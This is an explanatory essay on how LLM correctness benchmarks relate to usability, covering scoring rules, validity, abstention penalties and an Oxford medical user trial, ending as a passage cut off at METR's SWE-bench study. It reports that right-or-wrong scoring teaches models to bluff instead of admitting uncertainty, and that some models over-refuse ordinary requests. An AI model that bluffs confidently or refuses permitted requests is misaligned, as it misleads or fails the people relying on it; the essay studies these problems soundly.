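# Correctness benchmarks and claims about the usability of language models

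## What correctness scores count and what usability means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it to predict the next word across a vast amount of writing from the internet, and this training also gives it abilities that nobody listed in advance, such as translating a letter or writing a working program. Researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a new model will manage, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this as the reason for testing models. The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

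Developers mostly report benchmark results as a correctness score, the share of tasks on which the model's output matches a reference answer or passes a test. Announcements of new models tend to lead with these percentages. Readers often want to know whether the model would be good to use, which is a question of usability, a concept with its own history in the design of machines and software. Whether a correctness score can support a claim about usability depends on what the score counts and what the person making the claim means by "usable".

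### From prompt to score

A benchmark measures an abstract ability by setting a task and scoring performance on it as a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the scoring rule is exact match.

An invented item in the same style shows the steps. A baker packs rolls six to a bag and sells each bag for 3 euros; how much does she earn from 48 rolls? The benchmark stores the answer, 24. The evaluator's program sends the question to the model, usually with instructions for formatting the final answer. The model returns a few lines of working and a result. A second program extracts the number and scores the item 1 if it matches 24 and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody checks the working, so a model that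 reaches 24 by mistake still gets the point. A correct answer written as "twenty-four" may score 0 if the second program searches only for digits. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to check this extraction step for accuracy and bias. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed from conferences between 2018 and 2024, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used it alone.

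Multiple choice removes most of the trouble with extraction. The prompt lists the possible answers under letters, the model returns a letter, and the program compares it with the stored one. However, random guessing scores about 25% when there are four options. The format also needs questions with a short, undisputed answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gathered 2,500 very hard academic questions, some multiple-choice and some exact-match, because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to computer science. Each new question had to have a known solution that a program could verify. The paper says that a high score on its test would suggest expert-level capability only on closed-ended academic questions.

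Evaluators can test computer code by running it instead of comparing it with a stored text. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short programming problems. Each prompt describes what a function should do, the model writes the function, and unit tests run it on prepared inputs and check the results. A function that returns the right results passes, even if it is clumsily written. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) notes that HumanEval has no tests for style, documentation or security, and that the formatting of the prompt affects performance by 10%. Some evaluators also let the model try each problem several times and give credit if any attempt passes. The resulting score is useful to a programmer who has tests to identify the working attempt, but it overstates the model's value to anyone who takes the first answer.

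Many requests have no single right answer, so evaluators grade responses to them with rubrics. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions of the kind that they or their clients would care about. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a response, and has a weight between −10 and +10. Negative weights mark faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second language model, called an LLM judge, then decides which criteria the response meets.

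*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, scores each response by dividing the total weight of the criteria it meets by the total weight of all the criteria, then averages the scores over tasks. A response that meets criteria of weight 5 and 2 but misses one of weight 3 scores 7/10, or 0.7. Scores of this kind measure more than correctness. PRBench's overall score, for example, combines criteria for legal and financial accuracy with criteria for practical utility and the handling of uncertainty.

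A rubric score is also only as good as the judge. Akyürek and colleagues compared three judge models with human experts on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two of the models reached about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. Raw agreement percentages look higher because they include agreement by chance. For example, two graders choosing at random among three verdicts would agree a third of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses, Bordes and colleagues put the judge's agreement with human preferences at 80%. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of LLM judges, raw agreement of 80–85% on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. It is unclear how the paper reached that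 figure, since the chance rate it gives, one third, would yield a kappa of at least 0.70.

### What the accuracy formula averages away

Outside rubric grading, each item usually ends as a 1 or a 0, and accuracy is the mean:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here *N* is the number of items, and an item's *y* is 1 if the output counts as correct and 0 otherwise. A model that gets 170 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 85%.

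Every item carries the same weight, so a wrong date for a minor battle lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of a medicine. The mean also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. Results varied more from question to question on the tables, but repeated tries at the same question were more consistent than on the arguments. Someone who used a model for the tables could therefore learn which questions to keep away from it. That knowledge would help less with the arguments, because the model might get the same question right one day and wrong the next.

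NIST also distinguishes between two things a score might mean, accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Most people who quote a score presumably care about the second, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

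Even before scores are averaged, a 1 or a 0 doesn't show how long the model took, how much the answer cost or whether an ordinary reader could follow it, so an evaluator who wants to know these things has to measure them separately. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024) counted 76 benchmarks in OpenCompass, then the most popular benchmark collection on GitHub. Of these, 74 tested correctness, one tested fairness, one tested robustness and none tested privacy, security or efficiency. Benchmarks for those last three did exist elsewhere, and one collection is not the whole field. Evaluators tend to focus on correctness because, once they decide to automate grading, they drift towards whatever a machine can easily score, according to the advice for evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced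 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Usability as an outcome of use

The standard definition of usability comes from the International Organization for Standardization. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines it as the extent to which specified users can use a system, product or service to achieve specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources they use, including time, effort and money, in relation to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

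A tenant might use a chatbot to write a letter disputing a heating bill. Her use of it is effective if the letter she sends cites the right months and includes everything the landlord needs. It is efficient if the work takes ten minutes instead of an evening, and satisfying if she is content to sign the letter. The same chatbot may not work well for her father, who is typing on a phone in his second language. This is why the definition repeats the word "specified", and why ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and states that it is not an attribute of a product. A claim that a model is usable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the users, their goals and the context of use.

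Correctness bears only on accuracy, which is half of effectiveness. Even there the two differ, because ISO means the accuracy of what the user achieves, while a benchmark measures the accuracy of the model's output with no user present. The tenant can receive a correct paragraph on heating law and still misapply it to her bill. A correctness score also doesn't measure her time or her satisfaction. Correctness is still relevant, though. ISO calls the necessary technical functionality a prerequisite for good results with users, and a chatbot that gets heating law wrong will not serve her, however pleasant it is.

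A pilot evaluation by NIST (2025) came closer to measuring usability as ISO defines it. It took its notion of context from ISO 9241-11 and tested applications for three everyday purposes: finding out about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. The evaluators ran fixed prompts, as a benchmark would, but they also had some people try to break the applications and others simply use them. Accuracy was one of six scales on which these ordinary users rated the information, along with helpfulness, ease of understanding, completeness, satisfaction and how humanlike it seemed. They were also asked whether they had managed the task quickly. Results differed between the kinds of testing. On a scale where 10 is the greatest risk of failing to meet the requirements of use, one meal planner scored 6.30 under the fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users, while a television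 application scored 2.29 under the fixed prompts and 4.29 with ordinary users. These are example scores from a small pilot, so they are weak evidence of how large such gaps are in general, but they do show that fixed prompts can overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use.

### Usability and its neighbours

Capability is what a model can do under good conditions. To measure it, evaluators adjust their prompts until the model performs well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this practice, since a poor prompt reveals little about what the model could have done. Ordinary users do not have evaluators to improve their prompts. A model may be able to fill in a tax return correctly from a full set of figures, but a person who does not know which figures to supply will still end up with a wrong return.

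Usefulness depends on whether the goal is worth reaching. A chatbot that writes limericks quickly and pleases its users is highly usable for that task, but it is not useful to an office that doesn't need limericks.

Safety can even conflict with usability. If a swindler asks for a convincing fake invoice and gets one in seconds, he has reached his goal effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, but he will use it to harm someone else. ISO therefore lists the avoidance of harm as a separate outcome of use, and includes harm to people other than the user.

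Whether a model is fit for deployment depends on the whole organisation's circumstances. An assistant may draft excellent patient letters for a dental receptionist, but the practice may still have to reject it because it sends patient records to an outside company. Cost can also rule a model out. Levinson and Feldman (2026) observe in *From Performance to Purpose* that a technically capable model can fail to deliver value if it cannot run economically or at the required speed and scale.

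### The narrow and the wide sense

Writing on language models often groups usability with related qualities under one broad term. Levinson and Feldman divide "utility" into performance, interaction, operations and governance, which together cover cost, speed, privacy and resistance to misuse. Other writers use "overall usability" in much the same way, to mean usability plus safety, fairness, privacy and speed.

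Usability in the wide sense includes several qualities besides correctness. Naturalness is how much the text reads as if a fluent person had written it for the occasion. Refusal concerns whether a model declines risky requests without also declining harmless ones that resemble them. Fairness means serving people of different groups equally well. Privacy means protecting sensitive information in the training data and in users' conversations. Latency is how long a user waits for the first piece of output or for the whole answer. Throughput is how much output a system produces, or how many requests it handles, per second.

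Some of these matter even in ISO's narrow sense. Latency reduces efficiency because users spend time waiting, and stilted prose can lower satisfaction. If a model refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller because the request looks dangerous, she doesn't achieve her goal, which lowers effectiveness. The swindler's invoice and an answer that reveals a stranger's home address count against a model only in the wide sense.

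The evidence needed for a claim of usability therefore depends on which sense is meant. In the narrow sense, a good study of the right people doing the right task with the model could in principle settle whether it is usable, and a correctness score is a partial substitute for such a study. In the wide sense, even a study with excellent results would not be enough, because it covers only users, and the stranger whose address leaks is not one of them.

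## The argument from a correctness score to a claim of usability

A correctness score often stands in for a study of users, because the score is already published and the study would take months. Suppose a tenants' advice office reads that a model answers 90% of the questions on a housing-law benchmark correctly, and concludes that its clients could use the model to write their letters. The score alone does not imply this. The office is also relying on four premises, probably without having stated them:

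1. The score reliably counts correct answers.
2. The test items represent the users' tasks.
3. An answer that is correct in the test still helps when a person is involved.
4. The qualities that the test leaves unmeasured are irrelevant to these users, are good enough already, or rise with correctness.

### Why the conclusion needs all four

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The stored answers might predate a change in the law, so the 90% would measure agreement with repealed rules. The questions might be about shop leases, while the office's clients need help with mould and broken boilers. Clients might forget to mention when they signed their leases, and so get advice that is sound but doesn't apply to them. Or the letters might turn out well, but the company behind the model might sell the clients' addresses. In each case the office would be wrong to recommend the model,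 even though it scored 90%.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form of such arguments as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$. They borrow a comparison from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who likened the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the inference can fail even if the other steps are sound.

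Kane's own version has four steps, which *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. They go from a performance to a score, from the score to similar items, from there to the world outside the test, and then to a decision. The four premises above follow roughly the same path. But Kane was thinking of exams for people, such as a driving test, where the person who passes is also the person who will drive. A language model takes the test alone and somebody else then uses it, so the argument needs a separate premise about that person.

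Less ambitious claims need fewer premises. "The model got 180 of these 200 questions right" depends only on the counting. "The model would correctly answer about 90% of the questions that our clients bring" also requires the benchmark questions to resemble the clients' questions. A claim about clients getting something done also needs premise 3, and a claim that the model is usable needs premise 4 as well. How much premise 4 has to cover depends on whether "usable" has ISO's sense or the wide one.

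### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem earlier, in tests for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score is evidence about the quality the test is meant to measure. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A spelling test score, for example, is good evidence of spelling ability but poor evidence of literary talent. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat validity as a feature of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself.

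Evidence of validity comes in several kinds, and each bears on a different part of the argument.

| Kind of validity | What evaluators check | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | 1 (counting) |
| Discriminant | Scores do not follow unrelated abilities, such as obeying formatting rules | 1 (counting), and indirectly 4 (unmeasured qualities) |
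| Content | Items cover the whole task, including the parts that are hard to test | 2 (users' tasks) |
| Criterion, concurrent | Scores agree with an outside measure of success taken at the same time | 3 (help to a person) |
| Criterion, predictive | Scores forecast later performance in use | 2 and 3 together |

Authors sort these kinds of validity slightly differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), like the table, counts predictive validity as a form of criterion validity, while Bean and colleagues group it with a test's relevance to real-world settings. *Position* (2025), a paper on borrowing measurement methods from the social sciences, adds other kinds, including face validity, which is roughly whether a test looks plausible at first sight.

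Predictive validity would matter most to the advice office. Someone could check it by comparing the scores of several models with the share of tenants whose letters got the boiler repaired. If the higher-scoring models did no better, the office would know that something in the argument had failed, but not what. The benchmark questions might be unlike the tenants' problems, or the tenants might be misapplying good answers.

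Discriminant validity is in tension with premise 4. An evaluator who wants a clean test of legal knowledge hopes that its scores do not simply follow, say, politeness, while someone who reads the score as a sign of the model's other qualities hopes that they do. Both can be satisfied only if the qualities are correlated in models, as height and weight are in people, and establishing that requires a separate test of each quality.

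### How benchmark authors defend their tests

Bean and colleagues give the most systematic account of how much of this evidence exists. They searched 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining 522, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

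The reviewers also found that only 13.0% of the benchmarks had people rate any of the output. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

The findings on tasks are a bigger problem for premise 2. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language. Another 28.5% consisted entirely of constructed tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in made-up conversations. In 27.0%, at least some items were chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger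 numbers.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Fewer than a third (31.2%) compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and that comparison is probably the closest most of them came to addressing premise 3.

These percentages are less exact than they look. In a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers each read independently, their agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, a similar imbalance appears in another review, cited in *Measurement Without Validity*. Of the 84 academic and industry papers on evaluation it covered, 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and 15% did both.

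### Counting answers when a model can guess

A score can be inaccurate because the test itself contains errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions on average, and in 57% of those on virology. A gap of a point or two between models near the top of such a test therefore means little.

Right-or-wrong scoring also favours guessing over admitting ignorance, because it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers who optimise models for such scores teach them to bluff, as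 students do in exams with no penalty for errors.

Take two models and 100 questions. Model A answers everything, while model B abstains on 30 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy over answered questions | 70% | 92.9% |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 70% |
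| Right minus wrong | 40 | 60 |

A has the higher accuracy, but if each error subtracts a point, B scores 60 and A scores 40. The two models might even have the same knowledge. Suppose A gives the same answers as B and also guesses on the 30 questions that B leaves unanswered. If 5 of those guesses happen to be right and the other 25 are wrong, the totals match the table, and A's lead in accuracy comes entirely from lucky guesses.

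B scores higher than A across a wide range of penalties. If each error subtracts *k* points, A scores 70 − 30*k* and B scores 65 − 5*k*, so they tie at *k* = 0.2. The more accurate model, A, is therefore the better choice only for people to whom a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of someone collecting ideas for a café's name, who can ignore the bad ones, but not of a tenant about to send a legal letter.

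No figure in the table is safe to read alone. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that accuracy on answered questions needs to be read with coverage, since a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones doesn't remove the problem. A model with 20 right answers and 80 abstentions scores the same 20 as one with 60 right and 40 wrong, but the two would be very different to work with.

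Real models differ in this way too. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other entities. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave answers that fitted the entity's description 38.80% of the time. Llama hallucinated, giving a plausible but false answer, in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and users will leave a model that declines ordinary requests that often.

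Abstaining would matter less if users could tell a model's guesses from its well-grounded answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. A hedge is a useful warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong. But 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong, so the lack of a hedge is little reason to trust an answer.

Most well-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where an LLM judge applies a rubric that allows partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* checked four benchmarks a year later, and none gave points for abstaining.

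Some benchmarks penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions, which would give models A and B their scores of 40 and 60. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts four points for each error, so answering raises a system's expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

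Kalai and colleagues doubt that more specialist tests of this kind will change much while the famous ones keep their scoring rules. They would rather amend the famous ones, by printing a confidence threshold *t* in each question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected gain from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost one point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost nine.

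*Why RAGs Hallucinate* instead hides the penalty from the systems and applies it afterwards, to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues object to hidden penalties because no single way of answering suits every confidence threshold, so a model must be given the one that applies. That objection is fair for a contest between developers, but people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be, so the hidden penalty is closer to what users will meet and fits a claim about usability better.

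### Whose tasks the items represent

The weak form of premise 2 is that the model would do as well on new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough for this: the model's developers have not used the test data, the items are independent samples from one population, and there are enough of them. The first condition is in doubt for public benchmarks, since their questions can end up in training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but note that models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same sort, probably because of such contamination.

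Adding new items to a benchmark can change both the scores and the ranking of models. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic office work in 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks and sells evaluation data, extended it with tasks it keeps private. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on the extended version, while Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%. Of the five models at the top of Mercor's list, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the extended version. The new tasks may be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tasks are not enough.

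The change in order is more troubling. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend trusting rankings more than absolute scores because of results on ImageNet, a famous image recognition test. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did 11 to 14% worse but kept their order. Their advice would have misled someone choosing among these five models for office work.

The strong form of the premise is that a benchmark's items resemble what a particular user does. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, estimates how much American work resembles the items in any benchmark. It starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. The database lists 22 tasks for lawyers, for example, including drafting wills and supervising assistants. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks, had a language model match each prompt to the tasks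 it resembled, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

By this count the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5% of the list, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor then combined the result with another group's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, and concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

Benchmark coverage varies widely by occupation. Benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect these jobs about as much as lawyers' work. A law firm that buys a model based on legal benchmarks therefore has some evidence about how it handles contracts but almost none about how it handles administrative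 work.

Mercor calls these results provisional. The 90% probably overstates the gap, because the company left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved and those that only ask questions, and it capped the number of benchmarks for each type of job. But the five-prompt threshold is low and the list of tasks is incomplete, which could make the estimate understate the gap. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*, Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the database lacks. Even if benchmarks covered three times as many hours as Mercor estimates, they would still miss most working time. A buyer therefore has no score showing whether models do the uncovered work well or badly.

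### From a correct answer to a helped person

Premise 3 can fail even when the question is realistic and the answer is right. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a benchmark of professional tax work from Surge AI, another company that sells data to AI developers. It includes a client called Anna, who is planning to sell her flat. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be the better time to close the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Anna would need to know this if her sale fell through, and she had no reason to ask because she had never heard of the deadline.

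A strict scoring rule would mark the agent's answer as correct, since it settles Anna's question. Surge AI designed its benchmark to catch what such answers omit, so better test items can narrow the gap between correctness and usability. Some gap will remain because the test does not include a user like Anna, who might misread the advice or lose patience halfway through.

A person can also correct a wrong answer and still benefit from it. The tenant may notice that a draft names the wrong month, fix it and still save an evening's work. Correctness in the test is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for helping someone. Only studies with users can establish the size and direction of the difference between correctness and helpfulness.

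Premise 4 offers three alternatives, which are not equally useful to someone who has only a score. The unmeasured qualities are sometimes irrelevant. For example, a pleasant tone or a ten-second delay doesn't matter when an archive sorts old invoices overnight. The qualities may also be good enough, but somebody must have measured them to know that, and then that measurement supports the claim, not the score. The score itself can be evidence about the other qualities only if they rise with correctness. Whether they do is an empirical matter, and models A and B give a small reason for caution, because A is five points more accurate than B but makes six times as many errors.

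### Keeping the claim narrow

Benchmark authors can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that a benchmark need not measure everything as long as nobody claims that it does. In the last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, researchers who have weighed the evidence for each assumption should narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), which discusses tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, similarly advises evaluators to name the decision that depends on a test before they build it. The advice office could do the same. If it only has to choose which of two models will look up statutes for its trained advisers, a good test of statute questions may be nearly all it needs.

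Some benchmark makers limit their claims. Mercor's *AI impact on jobs* states that a strong score shows that a model completed a particular task, not that it is replacing a professional role. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) compared models with 12 junior accountants on simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37% and usually took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Barton limits his conclusion to the kind of task he tested, writing that leading models are now faster and more accurate than junior accountants "on medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks". He also notes that soaring benchmark scores have so far come with little or no visible gain in US productivity growth.

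The full title of the same article, however, ends with "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", without specifying the tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that AI researchers do the same, mostly reporting a good result on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability. Realistic tasks don't prevent this. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses GDPval to illustrate why benchmarks are a flawed way to anticipate job automation, even though hundreds of experts had worked to make its tasks lifelike. Claiming that a model can automate a job is much stronger than claiming that it is usable in one, but both claims rely on an inference from test items to real work.

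A narrow claim also does not change the incentives a score creates. Even if a right-or-wrong test is accurately described as measuring only knowledge, models trained to do well on it learn to guess, and users get those guesses. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change how well-known benchmarks score answers, and why more careful wording would not satisfy them.

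## What happened when people used models with high scores

Two studies from early 2026 tested premise 3, that a correct answer still helps once a person is involved. Researchers in Oxford gave members of the public chatbots that could solve a set of medical cases on their own, and counted how many cases people solved with them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people who run the relevant software projects whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests. Both studies found large gaps between the models' scores and these results, though for different reasons, and both used models that are now at least a year old.

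### The Oxford medical trial

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led the medical trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and revised each one until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed plausible diagnoses, which the researchers merged into an answer key.

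The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the website of the National Health Service. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers scored the conditions leniently, requiring only one match with the answer key and not penalizing wrong guesses.

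To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and asked the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

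People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them is at least 60 percentage points for identifying conditions, but about 12 for choosing a course of action. For Llama 3, the second gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The models alone were not very good at choosing a course of action, so their users' results had less room to fall. Quoting the fall from 95% to 35% gives only the larger gap, which is about diagnosis. The diagnosis probably matters less to a patient than whether she calls an ambulance.

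### Where the information went missing

The researchers kept every conversation, so they could see where relevant conditions were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Under 35% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The rate therefore fell by about 26 points between the whole-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the final answers.

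To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some information needed for a diagnosis. Seven of these people added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Someone playing a patient with gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Laypeople can easily make this mistake because they don't know which details matter.

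The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single unimportant term in the person's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Two people who played the student with the headache got opposite advice from GPT-4o, although both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario describes bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which may explain part of the difference. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of such a bleed, and a doctor would have asked about it.

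The second and larger loss happened when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is a poor guide when models rarely hedge their wrong answers. Some people managed the conversation well. In one case, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and the user guided it back to the right conclusion.

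Participants who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group on one question and worse on the other, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes. In ISO's terms, their satisfaction with the tool did not reflect their effectiveness in using it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, so a buyer could not reliably estimate users' results by reducing the benchmark score by a fixed proportion. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (tinnitus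 had six), so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one.

The researchers also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients cost almost nothing to use. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real people did, and their behavior varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted the real participants' courses of action and did not predict their diagnoses. Adam Mahdi, one of the senior authors, concludes in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI systems need testing with real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

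The trial also has limits. Nobody in it was ill, and each participant earned £2.25. A real patient knows where it hurts and has more reason to type a full description, although fear might make her describe her symptoms less well. The scenarios covered only common conditions.

The main objection is that the trial ran from August to October 2024, before models that reason at length before answering were in wide use. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. Their data give some support for this doubt, since the models alone already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, and more medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most five points. To help users, a newer model would have to ask better questions and give clearer advice. Developers may well have improved both since 2024.

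Doctors call this kind of questioning history-taking, and it is very effective. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper tests whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions first and correct unsafe plans. This test addresses the right weakness, but it measures the model's behavior, and a further trial would be needed to show that patients decide better. The Oxford figures are therefore good evidence that a gap of 60 points is possible, though poor evidence of its size today.

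### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

METR's study concerned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software projects. The model gets the report and the project's code and writes a change, and a program then runs tests on it. A score of 60% means that the model's changes passed the tests for 60% of the problems. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can resolve 60% of such problems in a real project, where a developer submits the change as a pull request (a proposal to add code) and a maintainer decides whether to merge it.

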